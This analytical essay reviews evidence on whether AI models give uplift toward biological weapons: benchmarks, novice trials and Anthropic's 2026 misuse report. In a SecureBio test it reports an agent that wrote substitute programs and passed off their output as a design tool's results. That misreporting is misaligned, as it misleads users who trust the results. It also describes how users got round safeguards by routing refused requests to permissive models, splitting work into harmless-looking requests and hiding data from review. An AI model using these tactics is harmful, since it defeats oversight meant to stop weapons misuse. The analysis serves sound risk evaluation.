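Surprisingly, students with GPT-4 did about as well as biologists without it on the magnification and formulation tasks (roughly, production and weaponization). If this result held up, it would matter a great deal, because policies assume that the need for expertise at these stages protects the public. But the groups were small, and the students were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI had also based each task on a different agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. Differences between stages may therefore only reflect differences between tasks.

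By July 2025 OpenAI was testing models on long questions about the same five stages, without a human user. ChatGPT agent and the o3 model, both with web access, scored above 20 per cent in every stage. OpenAI concluded that models with browsing seem able to pull together information across the whole process. The scores show that the models knew something about each stage, but not that they could have guided anyone through one, because an answer can earn a fifth of the marks and still lack a step that everything else depends on.

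The format of the questions also matters. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, every model OpenAI tried scored above 63 per cent, the cutoff for the top fifth of experts with doctorates, though none reached the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. Every model scored below the median expert's 42 per cent on another test, which required them to explain in their own words how to fix errors planted in common laboratory protocols. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different questions and different experts, but recognising a good answer is usually easier than producing one.

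### Two ways to build a benchmark

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark from 2024, is an older multiple-choice test. Its biology part has 1,273 questions on subjects such as reverse genetics (making a virus from its known genetic sequence) and past weapons programmes. The questions ask about knowledge close to the hazardous kind, so that researchers can share the test without revealing the most dangerous facts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which used the benchmark to test models, places it mainly in the ideation and design phases. A high score therefore suggests that a model has the background for planning, but it is much weaker evidence about production and delivery.

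Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) try to cover more of the sequence in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. They divide an attack with bacteria into categories, each category into elements, each element into tasks, and each task into queries that an attacker might ask. Their test has 1,010 prompts arranged this way. A developer who gets a worrying answer can trace it to the task it would help with and see which parts of the sequence need better safeguards.

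Ackerman and colleagues criticize older benchmarks on several grounds. A biology exam misses important steps in an attack that aren't biological. Attackers also differ in ability, so the same answer may be useless to one and decisive for another. Most benchmarks check whether an answer is right, not whether it improves on what a search engine would find, so the new prompts are meant to be ones that ordinary searching can't answer. The team also distrusts using harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Some agents associated with warfare have less public laboratory information than ordinary bacteria but more historical information, so a model could do better or worse on them than on a stand-in.

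In a pilot, 15 specialists rated 942 answers from an open model that Ackerman and colleagues chose not to name. The team had already excluded a few answers in which the model confused the bacterium Brucella with Brussels sprouts. The specialists rated accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public, and estimated how likely a user would be to accept the answer and stop looking. That last estimate is useful because a convincing mistake can delay an attacker by weeks, but it is still an expert's guess about how someone else would behave.

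### Novices with models, on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied novices using AI models. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks, each under just one of those conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

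Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard troubleshooting questions, novices without models scored 5.1 per cent, while novices with them scored 27.7 per cent, above the expert average of about 22 per cent.

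The models often did better on their own than novices did using them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on the virology test by themselves. This suggests that novices were not using the models to their full capability.

On one long virology task, however, models made no real difference. Novices scored 53.4 per cent with them and 58.2 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also made the result harder to interpret, but it fits the idea that much of the uplift on written tasks comes from finding the right source.

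The same trial offers some evidence on whether explanations are the safe part of an answer. Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to label what had happened in each response. Access to models raised the frequency of major error correction by about 37 percentage points but made no significant difference to how often participants explained things independently. The team thinks error correction may account for more of the improvement, which would support policies that allow explanation and withhold troubleshooting. However, 35 per cent of participants rated conceptual explanations the most useful kind of help, and only 12 per cent chose error detection. Because the labels came from a model and the estimate is very imprecise, the trial is only weak evidence for those policies.

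### Plans

Anthropic has run several trials in which people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, a harder task than answering questions because the parts of a plan have to fit together. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. "Acquiring" here seems to mean the whole route to having a weapon, which is more than the acquisition stage alone. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

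Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and had substantially fewer critical failures. A similarly designed experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because a real attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence. The groups were also small, so one or two unusually able participants could noticeably shift an average.

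Anthropic's more recent figures come from a narrower exercise, in which participants wrote a protocol for virology work. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the average number of critical failures in each group's protocols:

| Model the participants used | Critical failures, on average |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
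| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

Nobody produced a complete protocol. The newest model did best, but Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, so either progress is uneven or the trial is too noisy to rank models this close together. The figures also compare models only with each other, so they show how fast the models are improving but not what a model adds beyond a search engine. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, the graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

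In 2025, SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent a computer-simulated acquisition task with no novice involved. Full success would have meant that the model could reliably help someone obtain a pathogen by evading an established control. The agent got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models, but it didn't finish. On a different task, it failed to install a biological design tool, wrote substitute programs and passed off their output as the tool's results. An attacker who couldn't tell the difference would have carried on with a worthless design.

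### In the laboratory

Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic protocols. It saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think, though a trial of eight people can't support a much stronger conclusion.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the people behind the trial. The trial grew out of the fact that nobody knew whether novices could use such a model to get results in the laboratory.

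Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants got safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol or advice, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people assessing the samples didn't know who had used a model.

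Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance could produce.

Too few participants succeeded for the comparison to reveal much. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish. At the actual success rate, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a dramatic effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

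Results on the individual tasks favoured the models slightly more. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. It got further through the procedures too, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

### What the 1.4-fold estimate allows

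Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies in that range.

If 20 in 100 novices would complete a task with only the internet, the best estimate is that 28 would complete it with an AI model, with an interval of 15 to 52. Hong and colleagues put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 per cent, which leaves about one chance in seven that the AI models made no difference or lowered the completion rate.

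The trial makes a very large gain, of three times or more, unlikely on tasks and models like these. It proves neither that models don't help novices nor that they produce a 42 per cent gain. The pooled analysis also calls for some caution because Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

### Was it really practical skill?

Some of the trial's results suggest that the novices had the information they needed but lacked the manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because people learning to handle cells would rather watch than read. Participants with access to models also lost confidence in them between the second week and the eighth.

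But the results for individual tasks don't fit that reading. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, the classic examples of tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. DNA assembly went much worse than expected. Participants needed their models to analyse sequences and recommend the right pieces and supplies for it, and the models often got these wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

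Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found frequent incorrect advice. They concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

If the novices failed because they lacked manual skill, better chatbots won't help them much, and a developer can worry less about the laboratory stages when writing its content policy. If they failed because the chatbots gave them bad advice, novices will be held back only until models stop making those mistakes. The trial contains evidence for both explanations and wasn't designed to separate them.

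Zhang's novices had many of the same models as Hong's, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and got a large benefit from them. Differences between the models therefore can't explain much of the gap between the two results, and most of it probably comes from the tasks. Zhang and colleagues go too far when they suggest that models may be materially lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, since none of their participants did laboratory work in the study. They do call the effect in real laboratories an urgent open question.

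### From one stage to the whole sequence

An attacker has to get through every stage, and no trial has covered them all physically.

| Test | What it measured | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | People's written answers on five stages | Laboratory work; any connection between the answers |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Models' written answers on five stages | A human user; laboratory work |
| Ackerman and colleagues | Experts' ratings of one model's answers | A human user; agents other than bacteria |
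| Zhang and colleagues | Novices' answers and computer work | Laboratory work |
| Anthropic, planning trials | Written plans | Carrying them out |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory tasks | Getting materials, setting up a laboratory, weaponization, delivery |

Hong's trial is the most realistic test of production, but it provides almost no evidence about acquisition because the organisers supplied the laboratory and everything in it. The only evidence on weaponization and delivery comes from written answers. Nobody could ethically run a trial in which novices practised releasing a weapon, so the case for restricting help at those stages has to rest on how few innocent uses the help has and how much harm it could do, rather than on measured uplift.

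Olvera explains in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that success at one stage is weak evidence of overall success because the chances of completing each step multiply, which is also the reasoning behind xAI's bottlenecks. Seven steps with a 50 per cent chance each give an overall chance of less than 1 per cent, and making one step certain only doubles it to about 1.6 per cent. A model that writes excellent plans might therefore leave an unskilled attacker nearly as unlikely to succeed as before.

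The argument is sound for help with a step or two, but it is weaker if a model helps a little with every step. If the chance of success at each of Olvera's seven steps rose 1.42-fold, the trial's best estimate, it would go from 50 to 71 per cent. The chance of completing all seven would then rise more than tenfold, from 0.8 to about 9 per cent. This is only an illustration, since the real steps aren't independent and nobody has measured the gain at most of them. For the three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives a gain of only 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

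Olvera's calculation also allows only one attempt at each step. With three attempts at even odds, the chance of passing a step is 87.5 per cent, and the chance of passing all seven is nearly 40 per cent. Persistence could therefore matter more than any chatbot. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent meant roughly this when they worried about a resourceful novice who keeps going. But Hong's participants could try each task as often as they liked for eight weeks, and about 19 in 20 still didn't complete the core sequence. Some failures don't go away with practice, perhaps because the person repeats the same mistake.

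A model can also score well on separate requirements but fail to meet them together. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could design DNA that would assemble properly or DNA that would evade screening, but it couldn't reliably design DNA that would do both. Scoring the two abilities separately would have made the model look more dangerous than it was.

Even uplift across the laboratory work wouldn't translate directly into attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain. They associated it with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which would still be very bad. Such judgements are hard to make, and the same forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks,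 about five times the actual figure.

### Why a null result from 2025 doesn't settle 2026

For most of Hong's trial, participants used models that were already available in June 2025. They got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, with only days left. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models were more than half a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, and they also expect novices to get better at using models.

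The planning trials found no significant effect in 2023 but a clear one in 2025. Laboratory trials could show the same change, particularly if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, because newer models give less of it, at least on tests. Mythos Preview scored 57.4 per cent on the virology test, up from 48.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. But test scores were also high in 2025, and they did not reliably predict what novices could do in the laboratory, so a higher score in 2026 isn't enough to show that the barrier has gone.

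In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of the threshold for new ones. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources. This is compatible with Hong's result, because a well-resourced group can hire people who already have the practical skill. A model's help with design may be worth more to such a group than it was to an undergraduate who had never cultured a cell.

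Repeating the trial with current models would be the best way to find out whether they help novices, but it would need many more people. If 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded again and models doubled that rate, a standard calculation suggests that each group would need roughly 250 people for a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues had groups of 77 and 76. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce the number needed, but a longer trial would also leave the models further out of date by the time the results came out.

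## Requests that fit two stages: the research accounts Anthropic blocked in 2026

An AI company has to infer its users' goals from what they type, whereas researchers who run uplift trials know what their volunteers are trying to make. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published evidence of this kind.

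Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm or that it had caught a weapons programme. In all five cases, though, the users had bypassed its limits on where people may use Claude.

### Who the users were and what they asked for

Anthropic doesn't assign the cases to stages of weapons development, so the stages in this table are an interpretation.

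| Research | Apparent users | Help they sought | Nearest stage | How Anthropic responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Virologists using a reseller's platform, with work planned at a military institute | A grant application, later editing | Planning an enhancement | A classifier blocked the application; bans followed an investigation |
| Bird flu in mammals | A researcher with a credible institution | Study design, data analysis, editing | Planning an enhancement | Classifiers kept the work on weak models; ban |
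| Orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family | A reseller's customer, writing for a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | Planning the study of a trait | No classifier block; Anthropic traced the account to a banned network |
| Venom toxins | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them | Design on a computer | Little or no classifier blocking; ban for evading regional limits |
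| A bacterial toxin and a viral protein | A researcher in a national programme | Redesign on a computer, progress reports | Design on a computer | Little or no classifier blocking; ban for evading regional limits |

A classifier stopped the main request only in the chikungunya case. Headlines said that Anthropic had "blocked" these efforts, without distinguishing between a classifier blocking a request and a ban closing an account.

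The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic counts this case as a success for its classifiers because they limited the researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models. It estimates that the models gave mostly clerical help. This is plausible for models of that age, but it is Anthropic's own estimate, and the help included designing the study.

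The orthopoxvirus case is more awkward for Anthropic because it involved Opus 5, which is Fable 5's fallback for biology questions. Anthropic says Opus 5 can't give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5 can. Opus 5 may well be weaker, but it was still able to plan a virology project. It drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

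### The chikungunya proposal

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain that can last for months. Officials would struggle to tell a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak because the virus circulates naturally.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research into changes that would make a virus spread more easily, escape immune defences and cause worse disease. Such research can help people develop vaccines and treatments. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

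The investigators found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Its developers knew their academic customers disliked Claude's refusals, so they had the platform pass refused requests to a competitor's model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic didn't say which model this was or whether it answered.

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for a version of the platform that sent biology requests to more permissive models, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also edited research materials from the chikungunya project, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. Common Dreams quotes an NBC News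 report that Anthropic had blocked all the researchers' attempts. Anthropic did block the application, but it did not block the later editing.

The request fits both the planning stage, since a grant application exists only on paper, and the enhancement stage, since an enhancement is what it planned. It matches Anthropic's current clause, in force since November, much more closely than the vaguer wording that applied in May, because the current clause names transmissibility and virulence. Under OpenAI's taxonomy it would be High Risk Dual Use Biology, and a vetted institution could in principle get detailed help with it.

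The later materials described the altered viruses mainly as having lost functions. A filter for "enhancement" could miss that description even if the experiments were the same. Anthropic's current term, "adjust", is harder to evade by rewording because it covers both gains and losses.

### What outside experts made of the cases

Everything known about the five cases comes from Anthropic. It withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries because naming them could expose people to harm. As a result, outsiders can't check the account, and reporters had nobody to ask for the other side. Neither Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, nor McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports a reply from the researchers.

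Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning.

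Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from the report whether or how the research was related to a weapons programme. Armies also study infectious diseases to protect their troops. To judge a project, he would want to see the researchers' publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence that the country has an active programme. His reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's, which depends on knowing the purpose of the research, something Anthropic says it does not know.

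The users' secrecy is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it looks. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of one, but says it can also come from scientists wanting the best tools for their careers. Anthropic doesn't serve the regions these users worked in, so a scientist there has to hide their location to use Claude, whether the project is a vaccine or a weapon. The request to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports is stronger evidence, because the regional restriction doesn't explain it. But researchers also keep quiet about unpublished work for fear that rivals will publish first.

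Governments have the same difficulty with each other. Paxton and Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, say it is hard to know whether a country's activities are legitimate because modern biology is dual-use and the Biological Weapons Convention lacks monitoring. A chatbot developer sees some things a treaty inspector wouldn't, such as early drafts, but it can't visit the laboratory.

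Other critics focused on how much depends on the company's goodwill. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and disclosing the attempts, but noted that no US policy requires developers to assess leading models for biological risks of this kind.

### Where the stages run together

The orthopoxvirus application shows how close studying a trait can be to enhancing it. The applicants wanted to identify viral genes that shut down one of the body's antiviral defences, and to confirm that removing such a gene weakens the virus. That is the opposite of enhancement, but someone who knows which gene protects a virus also knows what to preserve, strengthen or transfer to another one. Gounder summarises the project as an attempt to help the viruses evade immune defences, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's description. The mistake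 is easy to make because both descriptions concern the same genes.

Anthropic's current clause, read literally, would forbid this work, because weakening a virus adjusts its virulence. The classifier allowed the work because it focused on weakening the virus, but the clause Anthropic later wrote doesn't distinguish between raising and lowering virulence. Under OpenAI's taxonomy, "modification" of a self-replicating agent is high-risk whether it strengthens or weakens the agent, and a member of the public would get only general information.

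An order for custom DNA fits both the acquisition and production stages. Suppose a vaccine laboratory orders the gene for a single viral protein. The order is a purchase, but because the supplier makes the gene specially, it is also an early step in making the product. Help with the order would enable the purchase of materials, which rules out OpenAI's Low Risk Dual Use Biology category. But a single protein can't replicate itself, so the order doesn't clearly belong in the high-risk class either. OpenAI lists helping someone get a dangerous order past the supplier's checks as an example of Biological Weaponization. xAI's 2025 list largely avoided the problem by putting acquiring and producing under one heading, although it covered only agents on official control lists.

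An AI developer can't assume that suppliers will catch harmful requests that get past its model. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that DNA synthesis screening doesn't bind the whole private market. Customers can also outsource much more of the production process than DNA synthesis. According to Inc. Russia, the sole employee of Mithril Medicine, a small drug company, used Claude to organise work with 11 outside laboratories and got encouraging results in mice in under 18 months. A request to draft an email to one of those laboratories would look like office work, but it might help with acquisition, production or testing.

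Stabilising a medicine resembles formulating a weapon because both products have to survive storage. BigHat Biosciences used Claude to improve antibody fragments, including their stability in manufacture and storage, and made and tested about 1,010 variants in ten weeks. OpenAI lists "stabilization" as a high-risk activity only for self-replicating agents, which excludes BigHat's fragments. A team trying to make a live measles vaccine for babies last longer without refrigeration would need vetting to get detailed help, because the vaccine contains a weakened virus that can multiply.

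Inhaled drugs and crop spraying share methods with delivering chemical or biological weapons. The maker of an asthma inhaler has to get a drug into people's lungs, and a farmer has to spread a pesticide over a field. In September 2001, American aviation authorities briefly grounded all crop-dusting aircraft, including those used by farmers, because they feared terrorists would use them to spread chemical or biological agents.

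Anthropic's policy bans delivery mechanisms for weapons, so it allows both the inhaler and the sprayer. But a classifier that applies the policy has to infer what a device is for, and it can get this wrong. OpenAI's high-risk class covers the "operational deployment" of a self-replicating agent. Applying this rule requires less inference about purpose, but taken literally, it restricts advice to farmers on spraying bacterial pesticides, though not chemical ones.

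### Design on a computer

The researchers who worked on venoms and toxins used Claude mainly to redesign molecules on a computer. The traditional sequence has no separate stage for this. An attacker was expected to choose an existing agent, obtain it and perhaps modify it in a laboratory, so the Fink committee's list covers experiments. Batalis describes two newer concerns, that AI could help an attacker plan and that it could help design a more targeted or dangerous pathogen or toxin.

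AI makes it easy to produce designs in large numbers. Inc. Russia reports that Claude generated about 35,000 antibody variants in a month for Divergence Labs, a company working on food allergies. Initial tests found three that attached to the target molecule and 20 that could detach it from immune cells. These results are useful for a drug company, but someone had to run the tests to get them, and a design is still far from a working product.

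A design can also weaken a safeguard at a later stage. DNA suppliers usually screen orders by comparing them with known sequences of concern. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025), by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, tested whether screening software would recognise proteins of concern that AI had redesigned. The team worked entirely on computers, with tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins. Some of the software missed many of the variants. After its developers updated it, detection rose to about 97 per cent for the variants judged most likely to work.

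The result matters for content policies because many rules and screening systems rely on lists of known agents. A redesigned protein may do the same harm as a listed one without closely resembling it. The paper doesn't show that the designs would have worked, since nobody made them. It also describes a practical solution to the problem the H5N1 board couldn't solve. A non-profit holds the sensitive data and checks who is asking before it shares them.

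Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues went further in a September 2025 preprint, reporting that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team synthesised the genomes in a laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These can't infect people, and the developers of the underlying models had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. A new genome has to be designed before there is any agent to acquire, so leaving out that data was a safeguard that no rule about acquisition could have provided. A chatbot's content policy also doesn't apply to a specialised model that other people can run themselves.

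Published policies differ in how they treat design. Anthropic bans designing a weapon, while OpenAI's high-risk class leaves out most of the toxin work because toxins don't replicate. The classifier on the models these researchers used was narrower than Anthropic's policy. Anthropic built it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and it let the toxin projects proceed largely unimpeded, which Anthropic says was "by design". Fable 5's classifier is much broader and restricts the whole field of molecular design.

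Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The cases support the claim that a classifier can't reliably distinguish a painkiller project from a paralytic one. They are weaker evidence that vetting can do so, because the researchers were real scientists with institutional affiliations and plausible medical aims. Anthropic also had an interest in this conclusion, since it already ran a trusted-access programme.

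### Work divided among many requests

A rule that judges each request separately can miss a project that no single request reveals. Anthropic's report has clearer examples outside biology. An Iranian developer of spying software made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards were less effective when he broke the work into smaller, harmless-looking web-development tasks. A Russian buyer used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, apparently for military customers. Each request looked mundane, but together they showed a plan to get round European trade controls.

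The three questions developers ask about a request don't solve this problem. A request to tidy a spreadsheet of suppliers serves no obvious stage of weapons development, contains little operational detail and very likely has a legitimate use. Fifty such requests would each pass for the same reasons.

The people doing the work may not know its purpose. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic says that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If a chatbot had asked one of them what the work was for, the researcher would have given an honest but incorrect answer.

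Scientists doing legitimate work also spread it over several requests, asking about a method on Monday, a statistical test on Wednesday and the wording of a paragraph a month later. Dividing work this way is therefore not suspicious in itself, and a developer has to look at how the requests fit together.

Reviewing a whole account can supply facts that a single message lacks, such as the institution involved, the direction of the work over several weeks, or inconsistencies in what a user says in different places. After the classifier blocked the chikungunya application, Anthropic looked into it further because of the military institute.

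More messages don't necessarily make a user's purpose clear, however. Suppose honest biologists outnumber attackers on a platform by a million to one, and an attacker is three times as likely as an honest biologist to ask a certain question. Five independent clues of that strength would reduce the odds that the user is honest to about 4,100 to one, and ten would reduce them to about 17 to one. Real clues are also much less independent, because a virologist who asks one question about a dangerous virus will probably ask the other nine. Account review can therefore find enough evidence to justify a closer look long before it finds enough to justify a ban.

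More than one person may use an account. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A reviewer who treated them as one user might combine a chemist's question with a virologist's and infer a plan that neither had. The chikungunya platform caused the opposite problem because its operator returned under new identities that didn't carry the earlier history.

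Honest users also lose some privacy when Anthropic reviews accounts. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. McPhillips describes them all as potentially concerning, but Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science. It had to examine those too to find the few with notable dual-use potential. Anthropic also points out that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" that could help governments prepare for threats, which may worry honest scientists with unpublished ideas.

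Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't store their conversations, so reviewers can't examine them later. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for safe access to advanced biology. The argument for retention is strong for the most capable models, where a missed project could do the most damage, but weaker for everyday questions about illness, which are often private and which a textbook could answer.

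A mistaken ban can set a scientist's work back by weeks, and a mistaken report to the authorities could be much worse, depending on the country. A banned user gets no equivalent of the court hearing that the 1990 American law gives the owner of seized material. Unless the danger is immediate, a developer could reduce the harm by requesting evidence of a user's role before closing the account of someone who appears to be a working scientist. That would also give the developer information it can't get from the conversations.

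Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity specialists shows how much a user's verified role can change what the safeguards allow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at the same simulated cyber operations under each level of access. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. With access for defensive work, they blocked 46 at some point. With access for authorised attack testing, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

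Biology would be harder to divide this way because vaccine work and weapons work overlap so much. Under the cyber programme, individual researchers with a record of reporting software flaws may qualify for defensive access, but not for attack testing. A similar rule in biology would exclude independent scientists from the most sensitive work, however good their reasons. Verification also doesn't currently help honest researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't allow Claude.
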